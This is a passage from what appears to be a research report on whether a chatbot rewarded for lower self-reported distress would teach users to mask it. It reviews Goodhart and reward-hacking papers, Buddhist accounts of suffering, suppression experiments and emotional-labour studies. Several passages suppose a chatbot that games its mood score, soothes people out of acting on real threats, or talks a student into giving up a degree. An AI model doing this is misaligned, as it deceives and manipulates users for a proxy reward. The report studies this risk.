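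The effect of masking also depends on who does it. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the error in a score to depend on the goal. If both follow bell curves, selecting for better scores still selects for better outcomes as long as the goal varies more than the error, which here means that distress differs more between people than masking does. In another example, the largest errors occur with the worst outcomes, so selecting the best scores selects the worst outcomes. A distress score would behave like that if the people in the most pain hid it the most.

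Gao, Schulman and Hilton, like Aouad and colleagues, test how well a model predicts a judge's ratings, and they treat the judge as correct. These experiments therefore don't cover masking, which makes the ratings themselves wrong. Training a reward model on more masked ratings would only make it better at predicting masked ratings.

A toy model by El-Mhamdi and Hoang comes closer, because its algorithm changes the user. It recommends content, the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the developer's measure underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the measure and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that scored best on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive, not compelling.

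A developer might keep the score and correct it wherever the chatbot exploits it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for simulated tasks such as traffic control. The method collects preferences between the behaviour of the trained system and a trusted reference system, and mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the original score overrated. It needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the people making the comparisons must be able to tell which behaviour is better. If two transcripts both end with "thanks, I feel better now", a judge would need to know something from outside the chat, such as whether the user's rent got paid.

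## The case for aiming at the causes of suffering

Even if a developer could measure felt distress directly, so that masking no longer mattered, some people would still object to a chatbot that aims to lower it. They want the chatbot to work on the causes, and they regard lower distress as a likely result, not the purpose. For the student, the chatbot would work on the arrears, the bad sleep and the shame about asking for money.

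Measuring distress over a longer period removes part of this disagreement. If relief lasts only until the landlord's next email, a reward based on felt distress over a whole year would also favour getting the rent paid. The disagreement remains when distress is useful while it lasts, or when it fades permanently even though its cause is still there.

### Distress as information

People born without the ability to feel pain burn their hands and walk on broken bones, often without noticing. Dread alerts people to more distant threats. It prompts the student to look for the hardship fund, and their messages may lead a sister or a counsellor to help. If a chatbot removed the dread completely on the first night, the student might also lose their reason to ring the landlord in the morning.

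Many alarms are false, however. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compared defences such as anxiety to a smoke detector, which people tolerate going off over burnt toast because a missed fire is so much worse. Suppose ignoring a real threat does 100 times as much harm as a night of worry. Worrying is then worthwhile whenever the threat has more than a 1 in 100 chance of being real, so a sensible person will worry about many things that never happen. Nesse used the comparison to explain why doctors can so often relieve pain or fever without doing harm.

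The same arithmetic is less reassuring for a chatbot that soothes everyone. Suppose 100 people each have a worry with a 2% chance of being right. Soothing them all removes 100 units of worry, but if the relief stops them acting, two of them ignore a real threat, which causes 200 units of harm. Measuring how distressed they felt that evening would capture only the reduction in worry.

Distress can also prevent action, since someone in a panic can't fill in a form. So the argument supports leaving people enough worry to act on, or helping them make a plan so they can act without it. Sometimes treating a cause raises distress at first, as in exposure treatment for anxiety. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, points out that therapists try to develop a capacity for relationships, empathy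 and resilience, and don't necessarily aim for patients to leave a session happier.

### Contentment under deprivation

The second argument concerns people who have stopped being distressed about a bad situation. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preference" for cases where a person stops wanting something because they can't have it, through a process they neither choose nor notice. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

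The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desire. People who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows called themselves ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural India, so Sen doubted that they were so much healthier. In a 2002 article, he noted that among Indian states, people in Kerala lived longest and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar had much shorter lives and reported little.

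These surveys covered health, not distress, so they can't show what the widows felt. The economist Bina Agarwal argued in 1997 that Sen put too much weight on women's mistaken views of their own interests and too little on the limits they faced. A woman with nowhere else to go may comply outwardly without accepting her situation. In this report's terms, she would be masking her distress, and a perfect measure of felt distress would detect it.

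When people really have adapted to a problem, no measure of distress would reveal it. Imagine that the chatbot gradually persuades the student that they never much wanted a degree. They leave university and move home, and a year later they honestly rate their distress at 2. Anyone aiming only to reduce felt distress would have to count this as a success, but someone who aims at causes would ask whether the student changed their mind for good reasons or gave up a degree they could have afforded with help from the hardship fund.

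### The Buddhist account

Buddhist texts also argue for treating suffering through its causes. *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, by tradition the Buddha's first discourse after his awakening, sets out the four noble truths. The first concerns *dukkha*, translated as "suffering" or "stress", which includes ageing, death, separation from what one loves and not getting what one wants. The second is that dukkha arises from craving, the third is that it ends when craving ends, and the fourth is the path of training that leads to its end.

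The discourse gives each truth its own task. A person should comprehend suffering, abandon the craving that produces it, realize the end of suffering and develop the path. The *Visuddhimagga*, a meditation manual from around the fifth century, likens the four truths to a disease, its cause, its cure and the medicine (Ñāṇamoli's translation, 1956). In *Right View and the Scheme of the Four Truths in Early Buddhism*, Anālayo discusses an early discourse that compares the truths to a skilful physician's analysis. Scholars disagree about whether the scheme came from medicine. Anālayo concludes that it probably did, in a book introduction reposted on dhamma.gift.

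Another discourse, *The Arrow*, divides suffering into two parts. When an untaught person feels physical pain, they grieve and become distraught, which adds a mental pain, as if they had been shot with a second arrow. A well-taught disciple feels only the physical pain. The untaught person turns to sensual pleasure because they know no other escape from pain. A chatbot that steers the student towards cheerful topics offers roughly the same escape, which the discourse treats as a further source of trouble.

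Sen worries about people who have stopped wanting what they lack, whereas the Buddhist discourses recommend giving up craving. Elster saw this difficulty and distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberate "character planning", citing Buddhism and Stoicism as examples of the latter. The fox doesn't notice its tastes changing, while a Buddhist trains for years to want less and knows why. But a contented person would have the same distress score in either case.

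The *Visuddhimagga* also warns that good states have look-alikes, which it calls near enemies. Compassion's near enemy is a worldly grief over things one wanted and lost or never got, and compassion fails when it produces sorrow. (Popular accounts often name pity instead.) The warning can also apply to helpers, since someone overwhelmed by another person's crying may mainly want the crying to stop. A chatbot rewarded for how calm the user sounds has a similar incentive, even if it has no feelings. The calm of equanimity also has a near enemy, the "equanimity of unknowing", which is the indifference of someone who doesn't see the danger.

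### Proposals for AI that draw on Buddhism

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues translate dukkha as stress and define it as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal state. They define care as concern for closing such gaps, and intelligence as the ability to find ways to close them. Their design principle is the bodhisattva vow, a promise in Mahayana Buddhism to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. An AI that followed it would work to reduce the stress of every being, however distant in space or time.

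This target is broader than a mood score, because something can be far from its optimal state without showing it. But the student's gap can close either because the fund pays the rent or because the student settles for less. Doctor and colleagues describe the optimum as a moving target that depends on context, which leaves open who should set it for another person. They also illustrate shared concern with cells joined by tiny channels, which pass signals so directly that the cells can't hide information from each other or tell a neighbour's injury from their own. A student, however, can easily hide distress from a chatbot.

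Building on this work, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* that AI be given four qualities. One of these, "boundless care", is meant to address suffering at its root. They warn against "dumb compassion", which means trying to help without understanding the causes of distress, and they accept that some suffering serves a longer-term goal, as in raising a child.

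One of their suggested methods fits that aim less well. The system would infer other people's well-being from what it observes and treat their distress signals as reliable, or give them high "precision". This would help a student who honestly types 8, but not one who types 3 to be polite, unless the system had also learned to look for causes that the student doesn't mention.

Their experiment tested how a model responds to harmful requests, so it has little bearing on whether such a system would find the causes of anyone's suffering. They gave 100 prompts from a safety benchmark to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with or without instructions based on the four qualities. Another language model judged the answers, and most of the instructions improved the safety scores. Sprigler (2026), in *Toward Contemplative LLM*, offers a framework for testing contemplative principles in mental health but says it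 is still hard to assess whether they help.

*The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion* (Miao, 2026) proposes an "ethical governor" for care robots that has a similar weakness. The governor uses sensor data to watch for signs of distress, confusion or unmet needs, and changes the robot's plans when it finds them. Unmet needs are closer to the causes of suffering, but a robot would often have to infer them from what an elderly person shows or says. All three proposals aim to address more than expressed distress but have to rely on it for most of their information.

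### Causes that a chatbot cannot remove

Aiming at causes may still help a widower or someone with damaged nerves, even though nobody can undo a death and doctors often cannot cure chronic pain. The first of the two arrows, the loss or the pain itself, stays. But fear of the pain, sleeplessness and the belief that life is over may add to the suffering, and these can change, for example through reappraisal, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

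The reply can easily turn into telling people in pain that much of their suffering is their own doing, which would hurt patients whose doctors have already disbelieved them. The ideal disciple of *The Arrow* doesn't grieve at all, and many bereaved people wouldn't want that. Turkle describes mourning as taking inside oneself what one has lost, and asks whether programs that imitate a dead person interfere with it by letting users refuse to say goodbye. A chatbot designed to respect grief might keep someone company without trying to reduce their distress. A sensible version of the causal view has to allow comfort when neither the pain nor the person's distress about it can be changed.

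Other causes can change, but not through conversation. A chatbot can help someone fill in a form, but it can't put money in the hardship fund. Doctor and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing what an agent cares about from what it can affect. Turkle argues that the money now going into AI therapy could train human professionals and rebuild community spaces.

The distance also makes changes in the causes a poor training signal. Suppose 30% of students in arrears get their rent paid without the chatbot's help and 40% with it. Most of the successes would have happened anyway, and by the usual statistical standards a developer would need about 350 students in each of two groups to detect the difference. Developers will be tempted to use mood ratings instead, partly because they arrive within the hour.

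### Who decides what the cause is

If a student says the problem is the rent, a chatbot that aims at causes might conclude that the problem is actually shame, drinking, or the choice of degree, and steer the conversation there. It could be wrong, and even if it were right, the student may not have asked it to look for a deeper cause. Relying on self-report at least lets the person who is suffering decide what the problem is.

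Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues address this objection in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, partly because people may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to understanding. They accept that such a system becomes paternalistic if it hides its values or pushes users towards a few approved ones. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". With consented guidance, users authorize the system to help them act on their own longer-term goals, much as a client relies on a lawyer's judgement but makes the final choice. For example, on a good day the student could ask the chatbot to keep bringing up the form, even when they try to change the subject.

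Consent answers the objection for people who know they want more than they are getting. It doesn't work for the people Sen's argument was about, whose wants have shrunk to fit their circumstances, because they have no reason to opt in. A chatbot could still tell them about the hardship fund without telling them they are unhappy. If it overrules them, it repeats the mistake of the clinicians who thought they knew better than their patients.

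### Where the three views disagree about facts

No experiment can settle whether a contented but deprived person needs help. But much of the dispute between those who would aim at what people say they feel, those who expect that target to reward masking, and those who would aim at causes depends on questions that evidence can answer:

- Does hiding distress, or pushing it out of mind, reduce it? If so, a chatbot that taught people to mask would do less harm than its critics fear.
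- Do people learn to mask distress when others reward calm? If they rarely do, their ratings could stay honest even when a developer trains on them.
- Does feeling better after talking about a problem mean that someone has recovered? If it does, the end of a conversation is a reasonable time to measure.
- Does the relief from reassurance last? If it fades and people come back for more, soothing them may maintain the distress.
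- Can software read distress from what people write? A system that could would need to ask less often, and might notice when a calm rating doesn't fit the rest of the conversation.
- What happened to patients when hospitals and doctors had to answer for scores of pain and satisfaction? Health care has already tried targets of this kind on a large scale.
- What do AI systems learn from users' reactions? The case against self-report as a target assumes that training finds the cheap routes to a good score.
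- Do chatbots that make people feel better leave them better off weeks or months later? If they usually do, aiming at causes would add little in practice.

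## Whether hiding distress or pushing it out of mind reduces it

The facial feedback hypothesis holds that facial expressions help to produce feelings. It therefore predicts that someone who hides distress by keeping a straight face will feel less of it.

The student with the unpaid rent could keep the dread out of their messages, try not to feel it, or try not to think about the landlord's email. Psychologists call all three suppression, but experiments have found that they affect distress differently.

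### Gross's model of emotion regulation

*Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) sets out a model in which an emotion begins when a person evaluates some cue, such as an email from a landlord. Certain evaluations trigger a coordinated set of tendencies, such as feeling dread, looking frightened and reacting physically. People can change the input to this process (antecedent-focused regulation) or its output (response-focused regulation).

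The student can change what leads to the dread by leaving the email unopened (situation selection), getting the rent paid (situation modification), turning to an essay (attention deployment), or learning that eviction takes months (cognitive change, which includes reappraisal). Once the dread has begun, they can still alter the emotional response, for example through expressive suppression, which means deliberately holding back the outward signs of an emotion already under way.

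Gross predicted that reappraisal would weaken the whole emotional response because it acts early. He predicted that suppression would change what other people see but leave the feeling unchanged, and would add the bodily effort of holding the expression back.

### The amputation film

To test this, Gross showed 120 undergraduates three short silent films: an abstract display, the treatment of burns, and a 64-second close-up of surgeons amputating an arm. Everyone simply watched the first two. Before the third, Gross randomly assigned the students to three groups of 40, each with a different instruction. One group just watched again. The reappraisal group tried to feel nothing by thinking about the operation objectively, in terms of its technical aspects. The suppression group tried to behave so that nobody watching them would know they felt anything.

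A camera behind darkened glass filmed the students, and four coders who didn't know the students' instructions rated how emotional each one looked. The students rated their own disgust from 0 to 8, on a form that also listed 15 other emotions to make the purpose less obvious. Sensors recorded signs of sympathetic arousal, the body's preparation for action, such as the fall in finger pulse amplitude when blood vessels narrow. The numbers below are average changes from each student's state before the film.

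| Instruction | Emotional intensity, as coders rated it | Disgust, as students reported it | Finger pulse amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | +2.27 | Comparison group | −3.25 |
| Reappraise | +1.03 | Rose less than in watchers | −2.70 |
| Suppress | +0.45 | No reliable difference from watchers | −6.08 |

Compared with watching, suppression cut the rise in the students' visible emotion by 80% and reappraisal cut it by 55%. But the suppression group felt about as much disgust as the students who only watched, and showed the most physical arousal. In the equation E = F − M, suppression raised M and reappraisal lowered F. A judge who saw only the film of the students would rank suppression first, and training that rewarded low visible emotion would have favoured it, even though it gave no detectable relief.

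The evidence for reappraisal also has a weakness. Gross told those students to think in a way that would stop them feeling anything, then asked how much they had felt, so some may have given the answer he seemed to want. Their physiological responses don't resolve this, because they were indistinguishable from the watching group's. Gross suggested that reappraisal may not affect the body, or that this film was too powerful. On the other hand, he replaced seven students who asked him to stop the film, three from the watching group, four from the suppression group and none from the reappraisal group. Losing the most upset students probably made watching and suppression look slightly better than they were.

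Gross and Robert Levenson had earlier shown sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 women, half of whom hid their reactions. In *Hiding feelings* (1997), they reported that hiding made the women feel less amused. It also increased sympathetic arousal during the sad and amusing films but had no physiological effect during the neutral one, which suggests that the arousal comes from restraining an emotion rather than from sitting still. Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, cite this experiment as one of several in which hiding negative emotion didn't change how much of it people reported feeling. A student who hides their emotions may therefore enjoy a joke less but still dread the landlord as much as before.

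Hiding an emotion can also affect whoever is trying to help. In *The social consequences of expressive suppression* (2003), pairs of women who had never met discussed an upsetting topic. When one of them hid her emotions, the conversation suffered and her partner's blood pressure rose more. Gross points out that people rely on each other's expressions to learn what others need. Someone who can't see that they have angered a friend won't apologize, so the friend stays angry.

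### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012), in *Dealing with feeling*, combined 306 experimental comparisons. Hiding an emotion had a favourable effect of 0.32 standard deviations, close to the 0.36 for reappraising the situation that caused it. These averages combine measures of what people felt, how they behaved and how their bodies responded, so on their own they don't show whether hiding distress reduces it. *Which Emotion Strategies Work Best?*, a section of an online psychology textbook, gives separate results for each type of measure, for broader categories of strategy. One of these categories, response modulation, includes both hiding an emotion and trying to suppress the feeling or thoughts about it.

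| Strategy | Felt emotion | Behaviour | Physiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive change, such as reappraisal | 0.45 | 0.55 | No reliable effect |
| Response modulation, such as hiding expression | No reliable effect | 0.90 | −0.19 |

The minus sign means the body changed in the unwanted direction. Gross's ranking therefore holds in a much larger body of evidence. Response modulation has more effect on behaviour, and cognitive change has more effect on feelings. A developer who averaged all three kinds of measure into one score would see little difference between hiding an emotion and reappraising its cause. A later meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in instructed emotion regulation success*, also averages across measures, so its figures of 0.26 for response modulation and 0.36 for cognitive change are hard to interpret.

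The physical effects of hiding emotion are less certain than Gross's experiment suggests. Zaehringer and colleagues reviewed 78 studies and found that suppression had small and highly inconsistent effects on measures such as heart rate and skin conductance. In one of the studies, four samples of 40 people watched disgusting films. Suppression raised diastolic blood pressure by 0.91 and 0.84 standard deviations in two samples, barely changed it in the third (0.12), and lowered it in the fourth (−0.31). Such results don't establish that politely saying "I'm fine" damages a person's health.

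Newer experiments also challenge the claim that hiding negative emotion leaves the feeling unchanged. *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (Jones, Isaacowitz and Ayduk, 2024) compared the same people under different instructions, whereas Gross had compared different people. Kara-Yakoubian describes its two studies for the news site PsyPost in *Expressive suppression can effectively reduce negative emotions under specific conditions* (2024). In the first, 163 adults aged 18 to 88 moved a slider to show how bad they felt as they looked at unpleasant pictures. They reported less negative emotion when they hid their expressions than when they regulated their emotions in any way they liked. In the second, 234 students reported less negative emotion when they hid their expressions than when they did nothing, whether the pictures were mild or intense. The instructions did not suggest that the students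 should change how they felt. In both studies, reappraisal reduced negative emotion more than hiding did.

These results deserve weight, partly because Gross's experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 40 people in each group, a comparison would miss a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about three times in four. Hiding an expression may well make a feeling somewhat less intense. But people also express emotion when they use the slider, and those who have just tried to let nothing show may hold back in their ratings too. The pictures also didn't leave anyone with a problem to solve afterwards.

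All these experiments differ from chatbot use in a more basic way. Gross's students hid their facial expressions from a camera, but they weren't told to hide anything on the rating form. A student who types 3 to a chatbot when they feel 8 is misreporting the rating itself. Research on hiding facial expressions suggests that this won't reduce their distress much, but doesn't test it directly.

### Culture and setting

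The consequences of hiding emotion also vary with culture. Snyder, Heller and colleagues (2013), in *Regulation of positive and negative emotion*, summarize research in which people in Eastern cultures hid their emotions more than people in Western ones, apparently without the poor outcomes that accompany the habit in the West. One proposed explanation is that restraint helps people keep their place in stable social hierarchies. These studies concern the long-term correlates of a habit, so they don't show whether hiding an emotion weakens it at the time. Gross's result, at least, doesn't come from white students alone, since 55% of his participants were Asian American.

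People also change how much they hide their emotions between settings. Snyder and colleagues surveyed about 16,000 people over four years at Burning Man, an arts festival in the Nevada desert that encourages self-expression. Respondents reported hiding their emotions less at the festival than at home, and the difference was mainly in positive emotions. They were volunteers at an unusual event, but Snyder and colleagues also cite a study of a more ordinary change. American students reported more suppression in their first term at college than in their last term of high school, and greater suppression predicted worse social outcomes.

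Suppose a university compares chatbot distress scores between new and final-year students, or between campuses in different countries. If new students hide more of their distress because they don't know anyone yet, they will look calmer than they are. The university could then send its counsellors to the wrong group.

### Trying not to feel

Experiential suppression means trying to stop a feeling rather than hide it. Webb and colleagues found that it had essentially no effect (−0.04), again averaged over all kinds of measure.

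Lemaire, El-Hage and Frangou (2014), in *Reappraising suppression*, reported a more favourable result for suppression. They showed 101 healthy adults two sets of pictures. People waited for any emotion to fade after each picture in one set, and tried to suppress it after each picture in the other. They pressed the space bar when the emotion had gone or they had succeeded in suppressing it. For negative pictures, they took about 15 seconds to press the bar when waiting and 10.5 when suppressing. Suppression also went with lower skin conductance and a slightly slower heartbeat, so it didn't show the bodily strain that Gross had found when people hid their expressions.

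People's ratings of the emotion's intensity barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.2 out of 10 for negative pictures. This was almost inevitable, because everyone let themselves react while the picture was on screen and only tried to suppress the emotion afterwards. The shorter times could also have another explanation. People may count an emotion as "successfully suppressed" before it has faded as much as one left to fade by itself, so they may have pressed the bar earlier in the same decline. The bodily measures make it more likely that something really changed, but at most the experiment shows that people can shorten a brief reaction to a picture by a few seconds.

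### White bears

The best-known research on pushing something out of mind concerns thoughts. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues drew on Dostoevsky's remark that anyone who tries not to think of a polar bear will keep thinking of it. They asked students to say aloud whatever came to mind and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. One group tried not to think of the bear and then tried to think of it, while another group did these tasks in the opposite order. When told to think of the bear, students who had already tried to suppress the thought had it more often than students who had not. This increase in a thought after an attempt to suppress it is called rebound.

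Wegner explained such results with ironic process theory, which holds that suppressing a thought takes two mental processes. The person deliberately searches for something else to think about, which takes effort, and automatically monitors for the unwanted thought, which takes almost none. The monitoring keeps them sensitive to the thought they want to avoid. If they are tired, rushed or busy, the search falters while the monitoring continues, and the thought returns. The distractions can also become reminders. A student who stares at a lamp to avoid thinking of the landlord may later think of the landlord when they see the lamp.

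Other explanations don't involve a checking process. People may think of the bear because they resent being told not to, and *Taming the white bear* reports experiments in which reducing the urge to resist improved suppression. Or people may notice that they still think of the bear despite trying not to, conclude that they must want to think about it, and do so once they are allowed to.

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies to test the theory's predictions. In some, people suppressed a thought under cognitive load, meaning that they also had a second task, such as remembering a string of digits. A positive effect below means that people who suppressed a thought had it more often, or that it was more accessible in their minds, than in the comparison group.

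| When researchers measured the thought | Cognitive load during suppression | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) |
| During suppression | Yes | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) |
| Afterwards | No | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Afterwards | Yes | 0.08 (−0.75 to 0.90) |

Wang and colleagues concluded that suppressing a thought makes it more frequent during suppression only when people are under cognitive load, and that the thought rebounds afterward with or without load. The first conclusion has better support than the second. There were only three results for rebound after suppression under load, and their interval includes both a large rebound and a large reduction. The overall rebound effect is 0.19, but was no longer distinguishable from zero after Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

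Wang and colleagues included only experiments that compared suppressing a thought with deliberately concentrating on it, and left out comparisons with people who thought freely. The figure of −1.38 therefore means that people who try to avoid thinking of a white bear think of it less than people who try to think of it, as expected. Load also makes concentrating harder, so some of the reversal under load may come from the comparison group thinking of the bear less. The result doesn't establish that a tired person who tries to forget the rent thinks about it more than they would if they let their mind wander.

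An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), found a small to moderate rebound. People with psychiatric diagnoses didn't have larger rebounds than others, although few studies had included them. Niczyporuk's recent review, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025), reports that 18% of the results in that meta-analysis, and 46% of those in Wang and colleagues', were in the opposite direction to a rebound. Niczyporuk considers publication bias likely and also questions the measure. People report their own thoughts, and it isn't obvious whether remembering the instruction about the bear counts as thinking of a bear.

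Unlike a white-bear experiment, a chatbot that changes the subject supplies the distraction, so a tired user doesn't have to search for one. Wang and colleagues excluded experiments in which people focused on a single distraction chosen in advance, because that method tends to reduce ironic effects. Webb and colleagues found that distraction improved emotional outcomes by 0.27, whereas suppressing thoughts about an upsetting event had an effect of −0.12. Talking about an essay may therefore give the student real relief for as long as it holds their attention, and the theory gives little reason to expect their dread to be stronger when it returns.

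### Training people to stop feared thoughts

Other research suggests that people can learn to keep specific memories from coming to mind. In a typical experiment, they memorize pairs of words. They then see the first word of some pairs and either recall the second word or keep it out of mind. In a surprise test, they remember the words they kept out of mind less well than words they memorized but neither recalled nor suppressed. Niczyporuk reports that this forgetting has replicated well in healthy people, and that brain scans suggest the prefrontal cortex reduces activity in the hippocampus, which retrieves memories.

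Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, applied the method to people's own fears. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they trained 120 adults from 16 countries by video call. Each person listed events they feared might happen, events they hoped for and neutral ones, with a cue word for each. When a cue appeared in red, the person had four seconds to look at it and stop themselves imagining the event. Participants did this 36 times per event over three days. Mamat and Anderson randomly assigned 61 people to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events.

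The first group's suppressed fears became less vivid and less upsetting, and they recalled fewer details of them. If suppression made fears rebound, this group should have got worse. Six of the 61 reported that suppressed fears had become more vivid, but five reported the same of fears they hadn't suppressed. Three months later, the suppressed fears were as vivid as the others but still less vivid than before training.

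After training, the group that suppressed fears also reported less depression, worry and negative emotion, and greater well-being. The other group also reported less worry and negative emotion, but the first group improved more on a combined index of mental health. People with high anxiety or signs of post-traumatic stress gained the most. Half of each group also practised imagining events they hoped for, while the rest imagined neutral ones. Imagining hopeful events brought no detectable extra benefit, which counts against the idea that a chatbot need only steer people towards cheerful thoughts.

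This is strong evidence against the old clinical warning that suppressed thoughts must return with greater force, but weaker evidence that suppression has a lasting benefit. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and three months later they no longer differed on the combined index, though the group that suppressed fears was still less depressed than before training. The paper's summary mentions reduced anxiety, but in the full group worry fell, while anxiety at the time of asking did not. The encouraging three-month results for people with probable post-traumatic stress disorder come from only 11 people who suppressed fears.

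All participants also rated their mental health after three days of individual sessions with a researcher. The neutral group had the same sessions, so politeness to the researcher can't easily explain the difference between groups. But only one group practised on their fears, and its members may have expected to feel better. The word-pair experiments support the claim that people can forget what they suppress, but they don't show that the improvement in mood would happen again.

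*Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* recommends keeping suppression training as one option for traumatic memories, "to be selected when appropriate." Niczyporuk likewise argues that whether suppression helps depends on the person and the situation. Mamat and Anderson's participants repeatedly faced a reminder of each fear and practised suppressing thoughts of it. A student who learns to type a lower distress rating does not practise this, and one whose chatbot keeps changing the subject may never face the reminder.

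The training targeted fears about the future, and some feared events are preventable. Mamat and Anderson measured memory, emotion and mental health, so we can't tell from their results whether anyone stopped preparing for a real threat. A student who has already applied to the hardship fund and can only wait loses little by learning not to picture an eviction, but one who hasn't applied may still need that fear as a prompt to apply.

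## Whether people learn to mask distress when calm is rewarded

Typing a 3 instead of an 8 probably gives the student little relief, so they need another reason to do it. One possible reason is that listeners respond better to calm. If people notice this and adjust what they show, a chatbot trained to lower distress scores could easily do so by rewarding calm, even if users feel no better. Airlines, hotels and call centres have unintentionally tested part of this idea for decades by paying staff to seem calm and friendly whatever they feel.

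### Emotional labour

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how flight attendants and bill collectors managed their emotions for their employers. She called this emotional labour, and defined it as managing feeling "to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display" in return for a wage. Employers set display rules about which emotions staff should show or hide. Most rules require friendliness, but a bill collector may have to sound stern. Christoforou and Ashforth (2015) write that companies teach these rules through handbooks and staff briefings, among other means, and cite Hochschild's finding that Delta Airlines retrained its flight attendants every year.

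Workers can follow a display rule in two ways. In surface acting, they display the required emotion without feeling it. In deep acting, they try to feel it, perhaps by imagining that a rude passenger is afraid of flying. *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads* (Grandey and Gabriel, 2015) compares surface acting with expressive suppression and deep acting with reappraisal, although surface acting also includes faking a smile.

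One review cites early field research in which the emotions employees displayed to customers were unrelated to the moods they reported, so a manager could not have judged morale from those displays. This doesn't prove that the job taught anyone to hide their feelings, since employers also hire people who are good at seeming cheerful. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which campus poll-takers did the same job under different rules about which emotions to show. Those told to stay neutral suppressed more emotion than those told to be positive, so the rule itself changed how much people hid.

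### What surface acting goes with

Hülsheger and Schewe pooled 95 studies in *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011). Surface acting, and the mismatch between felt and required emotion that leads to it, correlated at 0.39 to 0.48 with signs of poor well-being, such as exhaustion and strain. Their correlations with job performance were negative but small (−0.05 to −0.20). Deep acting correlated only weakly with well-being, but at 0.37 with customer satisfaction.

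Xu, Cao and Huo found a similar pattern in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Emotional Labour in Hospitality and Tourism*, which pooled 57 sets of results from hotels, restaurants and similar businesses.

| Outcome | Correlation with surface acting | Correlation with deep acting |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to leave the job | 0.39 | −0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Service performance | −0.11 | 0.26 |
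| Customer satisfaction | −0.26 | 0.36 |
| Tips | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Customers were less satisfied with staff who faked their emotions more, perhaps because they noticed the faking. Yet those staff earned slightly larger tips, so faking cheerfulness may still bring a small reward. A chatbot that asks users to rate their distress has no face or voice to compare the rating with, so it cannot tell a low rating given out of politeness from a sincere one. If the risk of detection discourages people from faking calm in person, it will discourage them less in a text chat.

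More recently, Humphrey (2023) combined 175 studies in *Emotional labor and employee outcomes* and also concluded that emotional labour can harm or benefit workers, depending on whether they use surface or deep acting. In *Emotion regulation resource profiles among employees*, a survey of 1,552 people, surface acting had a correlation of 0.28 with depression and 0.25 with insomnia, compared with −0.08 and −0.06 for deep acting.

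### Which comes first

None of these correlations shows that faking calm wears people out. A worker who arrives tired and irritable has more to hide, so exhaustion could cause surface acting. A rude customer could cause both. Grandey and Gabriel also point out that some questionnaires ask about acting and stress in the same item, which would produce a correlation by itself. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Emotions at Work*, reviewed 143 studies and still called for more research that surveys the same people repeatedly.

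Hülsheger, Lang and Maier (2010), in *Emotional labor, strain and performance*, surveyed 151 trainee teachers more than once. Trainees who did more surface acting at the first survey showed more strain later, but strain at the first survey didn't predict later surface acting. *Emotional Labor and Burnout among Teachers*, a review, describes a study that found the reverse in other teachers, who turned to surface acting once they began to feel exhausted. Both can be true, in which case exhausted people do more surface acting and become more exhausted.

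Diary studies compare the same person on different days, so their results can't be due to gloomier people faking their emotions more. Wagner, Barnes and Scott (2014), in *Driving it home*, followed 78 bus drivers. On days with more surface acting, drivers reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and more insomnia. But a bad day could still cause both the acting and the poor sleep. *Emotional labor as emotion regulation investigated with ecological momentary assessment* reviews 13 such studies, including one in which teachers did more surface acting when they felt angry or anxious. Response rates ranged from 12% to 90%, and the busiest or most upset workers may be the most likely to skip a survey.

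The clearest evidence of causal direction comes from an experiment, *Display rules versus display autonomy* (2007), in which Goldberg and Grandey had people take three calls in a simulated call centre. Those told to be enthusiastic and hide any frustration reported more exhaustion afterwards, and made more errors on the order form, than those who could express what they liked. The error count doesn't depend on people's accounts of how they felt. But a short simulation can't show that a year of such calls causes burnout.

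Enforcement by supervisors also seems to matter. In *Display rule regulators*, Wilk and Moynihan (2005) studied 940 call-centre employees and found that their exhaustion varied by supervisor, even among people doing the same job. Employees whose supervisors insisted on warmth towards rude callers were more exhausted, according to Ohio State University's *Supervisors Can Add To The Stress Of Jobs Dealing With Public* (2005).

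### Smiling at a stranger

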